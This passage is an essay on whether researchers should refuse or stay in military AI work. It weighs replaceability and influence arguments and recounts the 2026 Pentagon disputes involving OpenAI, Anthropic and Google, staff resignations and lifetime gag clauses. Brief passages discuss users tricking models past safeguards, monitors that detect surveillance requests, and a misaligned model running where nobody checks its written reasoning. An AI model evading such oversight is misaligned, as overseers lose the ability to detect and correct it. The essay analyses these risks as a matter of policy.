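The claim that someone else will take the post is plausible when qualified people are queueing for it, but many employers do not have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that some firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a refusal leaves them one person short. If a replacement comes from another weapons project, that project now has the vacancy. Companies may be replaceable too, and the next section looks at what rivals did after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

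Replacements are also rarely identical. MacAskill imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose replacement would save nine, so she adds only one by taking the job. The same subtraction applies to harm. An employer usually makes its first offer to the candidate it thinks is best, so the next one will probably be a little worse. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retreated from the group's earlier career advice on this point. Replaceability does make a person's true impact smaller than it looks, but people were wrongly using it to ignore a job's direct harm altogether.

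A simple formula shows how much depends on the details. Suppose a weapons programme will end in T years and an engineer would do the same amount of harm in each of them. If she refuses, someone fills the post with probability p, after a delay of d years, and does k times as much harm per year as she would have done. Then:

share of her harm that refusing prevents = 1 − p × k × (T − d) / T

All the numbers in this table are invented, for a programme that lasts five years:

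| Post | Chance someone fills it (p) | Delay (d) | Replacement's harm per year (k) | Harm prevented by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine programming | 95% | 3 months | 1.0 | 10% |
| Rare speciality | 60% | 1 year | 0.7 | 66% |
| George's story | 100% | none | 1.3 | −30% |
| George's story with a slower, less certain replacement | 90% | 6 months | 1.2 | 3% |

Refusing makes things worse in George's story only because Williams made the replacement certain and immediate. In the last row, the rival is still 20 percent more harmful, but a six-month search and a one-in-ten chance that the post stays empty cancel out the extra harm. The formula overstates the benefit of refusing if the programme runs until the weapon is finished rather than until a fixed date, because a delay then only postpones the harm.

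Skill can also count against refusing. Ruth, the engineer whose software tells aircraft from missiles, is worried that it will fail. A less skilled successor could write a program that shoots down more friendly aircraft, which makes k greater than 1, so Ruth's reason to stay is stronger the rarer her skill is. Someone who fears a weapon because it will work has a good reason to withhold a rare talent, since a better chemist, for example, makes a deadlier gas.

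Even if all four claims are true, refusing is pointless only if nothing matters except the difference a person makes. Glover recognizes that this view would excuse even a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do the job. MacAskill defends taking some controversial jobs to donate the salary. He classes work in the arms industry as controversial but rules out working as a hit man. One of his reasons is that the harm may be a side effect the worker doesn't intend. This reason applies better to an oil engineer than to a chemist whose product is designed to kill, though a chemist who only wants to deter an attack could also say that he intends no deaths.

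### Small shares and many refusals

People sometimes make a different excuse, that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers it with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

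The example of bandits stealing villagers' beans is a good answer to an engineer who is one of a thousand people improving a targeting model. It doesn't answer the replaceability argument, because if another bandit would have replaced one who refused to join the raid, the villagers would have lost the same number of beans.

Many refusals together can have an effect that one alone would not. Suppose a laboratory needs ten specialists and the country has forty. The laboratory can still fill every post after thirty refusals, but each one after that leaves a post empty. If thirty-five people refuse, the laboratory has half the staff it needs. The last five refusals cause this shortage only because the first thirty people also refused.

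However, Glover rejects the question "What if everyone refused?" because it ignores how other people will behave. A country that disarmed on the assumption that all others would too might be destroyed. A researcher therefore needs some reason to expect others to refuse, such as a public pledge they have signed. Each signature makes the next one more worthwhile, in what Glover calls a spiral, though he admits that nobody can say where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow. The machine-learning researchers who said in 2019 that they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons could start a spiral if they meant it.

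The belief that someone else would take the job can come true because everyone holds it. If forty specialists all dislike a laboratory with ten posts, but each expects another to accept, the laboratory can fill those posts with people who wish it did not exist. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) warns that people would use the idea of replaceability to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour.

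A single refusal can also have side effects. Glover notes that a scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Glover says in the English original, which Stafforini quotes, that such acts "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He concedes that these effects will not always be enough. They are weakest for an unknown scientist who, much like George, has a family to support and little chance of finding other work.

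### Barak and the Pentagon agreement

The replaceability argument can show at most that staying does no extra harm. Researchers who claim that staying does some good need the influence argument, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gave them a chance to use it.

In late February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would control its own "safety stack", the technical and human checks between a model and its users. Fortune (2026) reported that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Altman announced the deal with the Pentagon a few hours later. Critics soon found that its wording did not rule out some kinds of surveillance. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the agreement "rushed" and reopened it. The new text, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the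 Department of War* (2026), prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, even with data bought from companies.

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he personally would have preferred AI companies to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying. If some company had to do that work, he would rather it wasn't his. But since OpenAI had signed, he hoped the publicity would lead the industry to treat mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk and test for it, just as it tests for help with bioweapons.

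Barak says that people inside can start with the least risky uses, build checks that detect surveillance, and insist on very extensive testing before the models help humans select targets, which he calls "a very heavy burden". He thought it was too soon to declare victory, and doubted that there would be enough time to learn how to measure these risks. He does not say that he thought of leaving, or that someone worse would replace him, so it would be a guess to call this his reason for staying.

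Readers challenged Barak in the comments on a copy of *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. One asked whether he had read the whole contract. In reply, Barak discussed lawsuits and users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, but he did not answer the question. He argued that surveillance of a whole population would take so many such tricks that OpenAI could probably detect them. Another reader objected that a single step in mass surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis, and thought it a stretch to give OpenAI even a 50 percent chance of stopping a Pentagon acting in bad faith. Barak accepted that the problem was partly new, but thought the usual process of testing and fixing would still apply. His point about scale is fair, though a monitor can count suspicious requests only if it can recognise them.

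### Alignment research for DARPA

A similar dispute began the same month over money from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to apply for AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded scheme that would lend six of them a team of engineers for two weeks each to test a risky idea. Each researcher would work about four hours and receive $1,000. AE Studio argued that armed forces cannot use AI that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably, so they might fund alignment research on a scale that charities can't match.

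One critic replied that armed forces are the worst possible users of AI, and compared the invitation to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The critic wanted AI to have moral principles of its own, such as peace, but an AI aligned with an army does what the army wants. Defenders of the scheme answered that the Pentagon would build AI anyway. If alignment researchers stayed away, they said, it would build less safe systems with whoever was left, and the researchers would gain only the feeling that they were not to blame.

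The defenders are making Ruth's argument for staying. It is convincing for loss of control, which hardly any general wants, but not for the harm a system does when it obeys. People may also use a system more when it is safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army uses an AI system 1,000 times and it fails 2 percent of the time, causing 20 failures. Alignment research halves the failure rate, so commanders trust the system and use it 3,000 times, causing 30 failures. With 1,500 uses, there would have been 15. Whether the research makes people safer depends partly on commanders, whom the researchers do not control.

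Defenders also pointed out that AICRAFT was basic research with no particular application. But AE Studio had advertised it by describing what armies need, so participants had reason to expect military use. A much larger programme, AI Forge, soon followed. It brings together universities, frontier AI companies and security officials, and gives academics access to the most advanced models (DARPA, 2026). Its projects can cost $3 million or more and cover how models work inside, how to control them and how to protect them from attack. Much of this could make civilian AI safer too, if the researchers are allowed to publish it. People interested in AICRAFT had asked who would own the results and what it would take to publish them.

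### What the influence argument needs

The argument for staying to have influence works only if the researcher can change decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, which Bethe also used, that anyone who leaves will be replaced. Managers have little reason to listen to someone whose job anybody could do, and if they do have to listen, losing that person would probably hurt the project. A researcher who is an ordinary engineer but unusually careful can consistently make both arguments, but must then show that this care affects what happens.

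There is some evidence that staff at OpenAI have influence. The company rewrote its contract within days, but it faced so much public criticism that outsiders can't tell how much its staff contributed to the change. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Sarah Yager, who holds that post, first suspected it was a publicity stunt but now says she has had some early success in making the technology safer. This is her own account, and she still has the job. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI describes its role as helping to inform decisions about military AI, not making them alone. Truman overruled Oppenheimer and Fermi on the hydrogen bomb, and few AI researchers have as much standing as they did.

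The researcher must also know how the armed forces use the system. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said of military AI that "it's black boxes all the way down". Some OpenAI staff should still see more than most software suppliers do, because the company supplies its models only over the cloud, runs the safety checks itself and says that safety researchers with security clearances will be involved. But armed forces can also get a company's models from someone else. In 2023 OpenAI's rules banned military use, yet the Pentagon had access to its models through Microsoft, whose service had different policies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic*. An employee who stayed because of the ban would have been relying on a rule that did not apply to the Pentagon's access through Microsoft.

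Anyone who stays for influence also needs a point at which they would leave. Without one, the argument can justify every next step, because the worse a project becomes, the more it seems to need careful people. Rotblat had such a point at Los Alamos, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, reached hers in March 2026. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she resigned because the company had announced the deal before properly defining its limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy. Barak, who wanted much the same limits, stayed at the company.

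A leaving point works best if it is an event the researcher can see. Barak writes that OpenAI's leaders have promised to say so publicly if they start working with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, so an employee could decide now to resign if they make that announcement. His demand for very extensive testing would be much harder to use as a leaving point, since a manager can always say the testing was extensive.

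### Lending a good name

Having careful people on a project can make it look safer than it is. OpenAI argues that its contract will not lead to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and one reason it gives is that its own staff will be involved. Their involvement reassures the public whether or not they could prevent those uses.

If the staff can stop misuse, the public is right to feel reassured. Staff can also state their doubts publicly, so that staying doesn't lend the company their credibility. TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said the original contract left legitimate questions unanswered and that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI labs. Speaking openly is much harder for someone whose doubts come from classified work, because explaining them could be a crime.

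Another objection is that people's standards drift. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, later agreed to supply models to Anduril, and by 2026 was working on classified networks. It then hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as army secretary, which *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes as part of a "trend" towards defence work. An employee who joined in 2023 under the ban could have accepted each step because it was only slightly worse than the last.

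MacAskill sees a similar danger for idealists who take lucrative jobs and gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests they declare their intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing. A military researcher could do the same by telling friends outside the company what would make them resign.

People can change their standards without being corrupted. Someone who opposed all military AI in 2021 might have changed their mind when Russia invaded Ukraine, and holding them to the earlier opinion would be odd. To judge such a change, it helps to know what prompted it and whether it came before or after their employer signed a military contract.

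## What has happened when researchers objected

People who argue about whether to leave or stay usually have to guess how the employer or the army would respond. Several disputes over military AI since 2018 provide examples. Google gave up a Pentagon project after its staff revolted, and another company took it on. Anthropic refused to drop two conditions and lost its Pentagon business. Google's staff protested again in 2026, without success.

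### Project Maven

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who asked what America would do if its rivals went "to Terminators", started Project Maven in April 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Its first job was to apply AI to drone video. Google supplied software that could recognise objects in the footage so that analysts would not have to watch all of it.

Few people at Google knew about this until the engineer Liz Fong-Jones wrote about it on an internal blog. According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, many engineers came to fear that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. Google replied that the software only flagged images for a human to look at.

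In April 2018 Google employees sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 people, nearly 5 percent of the workforce, eventually signed the letter. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year.

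The signers got much of what they asked for, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. But the Pentagon carried on with Maven, so their protest only changed who built it. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, months before the protest, so the Pentagon was never short of possible suppliers. Palantir took over much of the work. Its Maven Smart System now helps military staff identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The engineers had been right about where the technology was heading.

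Google's restraint didn't last either. By 2022 it had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and on 4 February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

The protest had an unplanned effect on Google's reputation, because a supplier that gives in to its staff once can look unreliable to a military customer for years. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to depend on Google because it had walked away from Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

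### Anthropic's two conditions

In the Anthropic dispute, the company itself objected. It had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses of the company's Claude models, while Anthropic wanted only two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

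The Pentagon has a good argument for its position. Voters choose the government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, while nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what he asks. The reply is that "lawful" covers a great deal. Turner points out that lawmakers wrote America's surveillance laws without AI in mind, so software that builds profiles of millions of people from bulk data may well be legal. The company could also do little to check how the military used its models. Turner says that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know whether Claude played any part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

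In February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation. He first said that military contractors must stop using Claude altogether, then limited the ban to their work for the Pentagon.

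Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. The judge had called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government was punishing the company for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

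ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that, because Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter the model to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that only its conduct mattered. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

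Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the full court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their complaint that Hegseth announced his conclusion first and found reasons for it later. His formal determination came four days after his public announcement. The officials also warned that no company could keep a promise to build AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted.

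That warning seems justified, because the majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI told its staff that the government would not force it to make a model comply after a refusal. That is a similar restriction, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. The judges may still be right about the law, since a statute can give a minister more discretion than is wise.

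Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

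### Was Anthropic replaced?

The dispute is a good test of the replaceability argument. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. By May, eight companies had agreed to put their AI on classified networks. Turner reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, called these deals a "counterstatement" to the dispute and said the department would never again rely on a single AI provider.

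The Pentagon took much longer to switch to other models than to sign agreements for them. By September, more than six months after the deadline, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work. It could keep using Claude during the switch, so the refusal probably left no gap in supply. The substitutes may not be as good at everything, since the former officials note that the Pentagon remains interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills.

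The Pentagon replaced Anthropic as a supplier, but outsiders can't tell whether another company's model now does either of the two jobs Anthropic refused. OpenAI says its own contract rules out both, and any such work would be done on a classified network. The public evidence therefore can't support the claim that Anthropic's refusal changed nothing, or the claim that it prevented an autonomous weapon.

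Anthropic's refusal had mixed effects on the other companies. It made the wording of military AI contracts a public controversy, and OpenAI rewrote its own within days. But the companies also saw what happened to Anthropic. Turner sent memos to Google's lawyers warning that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use it in every later negotiation with Google. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but Google did not. The Pentagon has meanwhile made itself less vulnerable to refusals by using eight suppliers. If seven dropped out, it would still have one, although that one might charge more and deliver less.

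Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI in March put less pressure on the Pentagon deal than her seniority might suggest. She worked on robotics, and the Pentagon was buying language models, so OpenAI could still deliver what it had promised without her. Her objection to the rushed announcement was also narrow, and she had no control over whether the eventual limits would satisfy her.

### The second protest at Google

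Google DeepMind's researchers had more reason than most to expect their employer to limit its military work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the military would not use DeepMind's AI. In 2018 DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind workers wrote to Google in 2024 asking it to drop its military contracts, which they thought broke Google's own rules.

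Hassabis then co-wrote the 2025 announcement that removed the bans from Google's principles. In an interview he said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He also said the principles hadn't changed, because they had always been based on the idea that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Turner objects that you commit to a principle in advance so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. Hassabis may be right that the world had changed, which would be a good reason to change the principles but not to say they had stayed the same.

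Alex Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind. In early 2026 he was trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to America's immigration authorities, but when the Pentagon began to press AI companies for contracts without restrictions, he turned to that issue instead. He concentrated on Dean because he thought Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might care a great deal about losing a few people it could not replace. He also distrusted large coalitions, because management could break one up by offering some members bonuses to stay.

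Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. In March, Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times reported that these signatures added to some officials' doubts about Google. The people who wrote the petition had left out any protection against surveillance for non-Americans to improve their chances. Turner regrets this because they made a concession before negotiations began.

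Turner used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for what Google should offer the Pentagon. It would have required human control over each use of force and stopped the company's AI from turning bulk data into intelligence about people not already under investigation. It would have allowed missile defence, logistics and the analysis of identified suspects. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him a verdict, and that some of their staff liked the idea but told him an answer would take months. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that Google told Business Insider it had been receptive to Turner's ideas.

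In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reject all classified work, which they called the only way to guarantee that Google would not become associated with inhumane uses of AI. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong line to draw. Within days, news broke that Google had made the deal. Turner learned of it from a chat group just before midnight and says Google never announced it internally. Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

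The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to the press report that Turner reproduces, both sides also agree that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons, for choosing targets or for mass surveillance at home without "appropriate human oversight and control". Turner considers this wording non-binding. It also leaves "appropriate" undefined, and the oversight condition might apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, in which case the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance as long as somebody oversaw it. The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operations, and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

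### Why the protest failed this time

About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, or 0.3 percent, signed the April letter, compared with nearly 5 percent who signed the Maven letter in 2018. Opinion changed less than these figures suggest, because the April letter had little time to gather signatures before the news broke, while the Maven letter circulated for weeks. But Pichai could see that far fewer employees were protesting.

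He also had more to lose by giving way. Maven was a small contract in 2018, and the government did not threaten Google for dropping it. By April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted one of Google's competitors, and other suppliers were ready to take the work. In a 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company had dropped its ban on military AI because it feared the administration would otherwise treat it badly. Hinton said he had no inside information, but his guess is plausible.

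The type of contract probably mattered as well. The Maven engineers could point to a single product with an obvious use, whereas nobody can tell from a contract for a general-purpose model how it will be used. According to Bloomberg reporting that Turner cites, Google had pulled out of the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers could assess a drone swarm because they knew what it was for. Under the April agreement, the company may never learn about individual uses, so its reviewers have nothing to assess.

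### The people who resigned

At least four people left Google in 2026 over its military work. Three of them worked at DeepMind.

| Name | Work at Google | Departure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | AI safety research, DeepMind | June | The contract has no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance |
| René Mayrhofer | Android security | Notice period from June to August | Management has "lost its moral compass" |
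| Andreas Kirsch | Senior research scientist, DeepMind | Early October | Oversight is too weak, and today's models are not robust enough for military use |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, DeepMind | October | Google is helping the American and Israeli armed forces |

Apart from the risk of war crimes, Turner had also decided that the deal was dangerous because a misaligned model would have weak supervision and access to powerful people. Developers can often spot a model that is pursuing the wrong objective by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects Google's models to run on isolated military computers, where Google's staff cannot see that reasoning and the armed forces may have nobody trained to check it. He is partly guessing about how the computers are set up, but the Pentagon is unlikely to send classified questions to Google's ordinary servers.

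Kirsch's objection is closer to an engineer's complaint that a product isn't ready. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He also said Google seemed to have little ability to see how the Pentagon was using its AI.

Liguori's objections were broader. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her job when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract through which Google provides cloud computing and AI to Israel. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation letter urged colleagues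 to "stay human". She wrote that she could imagine a world in which AI benefits humanity, but that racing to deploy AI agents in this one would be a "net evil".

A better contract might have kept Turner, who was willing to help with missile defence, though he says he would probably have stayed only a few more months anyway. Better monitoring would have met at least some of Kirsch's complaints. Google probably couldn't have satisfied Liguori without giving up military customers and slowing its work on general-purpose AI. All three left Google within five months, but a manager would have been wrong to treat them as one movement with one demand.

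The researchers objected to what the contract allows and to the fact that Google might never find out how its models were used. None of them could say that the models had killed anyone, and IBTimes UK notes that there is no public evidence of the models selecting targets on their own. Google told the BBC that it reviews all its public-sector contracts in a consistent way and checks that they comply with its AI principles, but those principles no longer contain the bans.

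Turner was unemployed when he published his account in July, and says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Few people with his skills stay unemployed for long, but he had given up a job he loved and, by his own account, changed very little. He thinks the brief he helped organise made the Pentagon hesitate, but Google still signed.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori told the BBC that she was breaking her contract by speaking, because it in principle forbade her to criticise Google "for the duration of my life". She said colleagues were scared of retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it has dedicated channels where staff can raise concerns safely, and strict policies against retaliation.

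On the day her interview appeared, Kirsch published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it had no exception for whistleblowing. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had made a formal complaint about it in September without result. Other DeepMind staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause.

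Google partly gave way. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and in November Google said that new contracts would no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. It did not say it would amend existing contracts, so thousands of people may have to rely on the executive's statement.

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as revealing a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. But this may not help a researcher who objects to military AI, because the Pentagon agreement covers lawful uses, and someone who thinks a lawful use is wrong has no crime to report. They might argue that a badly tested targeting system endangers people's safety, but few would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

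The clause can also silence people even if it can't be enforced. One employee said that if Google couldn't enforce it, the only reason to have it was to intimidate people. A former DeepMind engineer is suing the company, claiming that it unlawfully dismissed them for raising concerns about sales to the Israeli military, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. The engineer had used internal forums, emails and flyers. Whatever the courts decide, colleagues who hear about the case may doubt that the official channels are safe.

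### What the people who stayed may think

The 99.7 percent of Google's staff who did not sign the April letter did not necessarily approve of the deal. Most of them don't build AI models, many may never have seen the letter, and the atmosphere Liguori describes gives others a reason to keep quiet. But some surely think that a democracy's armed forces should have the best technology available, and they had no reason to write to Pichai about it.

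The resignation dates suggest that researchers who object may take months to leave. Kirsch and Liguori both stayed for more than five months after the deal, so anyone counting objectors in July would have put them among the people who stayed. Turner, writing that month, knew of only one other person who had left over it. People may need time to find other work, finish a project, or make up their minds. They may also try other things first. Fortune (2026) reports that in May DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise, and asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

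In a 2019 survey, 31 percent of machine-learning researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. Far fewer than 31 percent of DeepMind's staff left in 2026. This may show that people overestimate their own courage when they answer surveys. But Google never told its staff that they would be researching autonomous weapons. It sold a general product under a contract that mentions such weapons only to say that the Pentagon should not use the product for them without oversight. An employee with a firm rule against building weapons could sincerely doubt that working on this product broke the rule.

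Turner draws stronger conclusions about senior people, especially Dean. He argues that Dean had the power to stop the deal and that the 2018 pledge committed him to leave if it went ahead. Since Google signed without any binding limits, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave. The inference is weak, because Dean might have made the threat and failed, or made it too late for Google to back out easily. Turner had lunch with him in March but keeps the conversation private, and he warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of such exchanges. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Dean's departure from Google, but that does not settle whether he had threatened to leave over the deal, because people leave after 27 years for many reasons.

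Turner is more convincing when he says that people who signed the pledge owe the public an explanation. They could explain how staying is consistent with it, say that they have changed their minds, or leave. Hassabis has come closest to explaining. He tried to negotiate a legal structure that would protect DeepMind's safety decisions from Google, failed, and decided that it was better to win Google's trust and have a say in its decisions. This is the influence argument, made by someone with far more power than most researchers. Turner asks what that influence achieved. The April contract suggests it achieved little, though only people inside Google know whether there was an even worse draft.

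### Working on arms control

After refusing to make bombs, Joseph Rotblat helped to start the Pugwash Conferences in 1957. At these private meetings, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control nuclear weapons. They could try out ideas that their governments were not ready to propose, then talk to officials at home. Historians often credit Pugwash with helping to prepare the ground for the test ban of 1963 and the limits on missile defence of 1972. Its exact contribution is impossible to measure because the governments had their own reasons to sign. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

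Scientists made a clearer difference through verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, so seismologists had to learn to tell them apart. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to design a network that could detect secret tests, and Hans Bethe was one of the American advisers. Their governments could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The weapons designers at Livermore continued underground testing for almost thirty years.

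The seismologists kept working on how to detect nuclear tests. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a team of American scientists, sent by a private environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. This undermined the old assumption that Moscow would never accept foreign monitors. Scientists later built a worldwide monitoring network for the comprehensive test ban of 1996, which has made cheating hard to hide and has picked up all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The treaty has never come into force because some of the governments whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 had no inspections, which made the Soviet biological weapons programme much easier to hide.

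Limits on military AI are harder to verify than a ban on nuclear tests. A software update, which satellites cannot detect, may allow a drone to attack without a pilot's approval. Training a frontier model is easier to detect because it takes thousands of specialised chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check what such chips are doing, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. They think states could eventually combine these methods to check each other's compliance, but many of the tools have not yet been built or properly tested. None of the six methods would reveal much about a small guidance module on a drone.

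Turner's proposal applies the same thinking to a company and its own government. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check that the armed forces were keeping to the contract, so the company would not need to read secret plans or trust the Pentagon. Turner has published a version that any AI company could adopt. A government that wants no limits has little reason to accept an auditor, but one that says it already respects them would find it awkward to explain a refusal.

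Researchers have found it easier to back limits in general than in a particular dispute. In September 2025 more than 300 people, including Stuart Russell and 15 winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes, signed a call for international red lines on AI, with lethal autonomous weapons among the examples. The following February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner asked Russell at a conference in Paris to make a public statement. Russell told the audience that a company's right to refuse such uses ought to be protected, and that the organisation he had founded would try to poll its members if there was time. According to Turner, it held no poll and made no statement, then or during the two months before Google signed. Russell may have thought a public fight with the American government would damage the campaign for a treaty, but Turner says he also got no answer when he asked for private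 introductions.

Researchers can do some of this work without leaving a weapons laboratory. Los Alamos and Sandia supplied the detectors for the Vela satellites, which watched for secret nuclear explosions. The United States began launching the satellites in October 1963, a week after the test ban took effect. The laboratories' staff knew what flash and radiation to look for because their laboratories had spent years making bombs. Similarly, an engineer who has trained frontier models knows which records a company or army would have to falsify to cheat.
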